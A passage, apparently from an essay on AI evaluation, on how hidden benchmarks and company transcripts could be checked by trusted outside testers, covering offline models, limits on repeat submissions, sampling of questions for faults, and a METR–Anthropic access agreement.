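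This works best for models that anyone can download, because the holder can run them on a computer with no internet connection. Questions for a commercial model normally pass through the developer's servers. The developer could promise not to keep them, or install the model on a secure machine that the holder or a neutral host controls. Developers would probably resist installing it elsewhere, because a stolen copy of a leading model could be very valuable and dangerous.

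The holder also has to limit repeat attempts. Suppose a developer submits 50 versions of a model that all have a true success rate of 60%, and their errors are independent. The best version would score about 68% on 200 questions by luck. The effect would be smaller in practice because versions of one model make similar mistakes. The entry should still state how many versions the developer submitted.

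Someone has to read the questions to judge their quality; sending a model to the data isn't enough. A trusted tester could read them without publishing them. The tester would check that the file matches the hash, then read a random sample of questions with their answers and regrade some transcripts. If 20 of the 200 questions were faulty, a sample of 30 would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. The tester could then publish the number of faults and their general type, such as "answer key wrong" or "two answers defensible".

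METR's agreement with Anthropic is the closest existing arrangement, though it covers transcripts of known incidents rather than the quality of a test. It lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. Anyone checking a hidden test would need similar freedom to choose the sample, because the test's owner could leave out bad questions when picking the 30.

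Outside researchers could also write a rule for spotting a certain kind of behavior, which the company would run on its transcripts before returning the number of matches. A trusted tester could read a sample of the matches, and of the transcripts that didn't match, to see how well the rule worked. Companies would agree to this more readily than to handing over millions of transcripts, and outsiders could look for problems that the company hadn't thought to search for.
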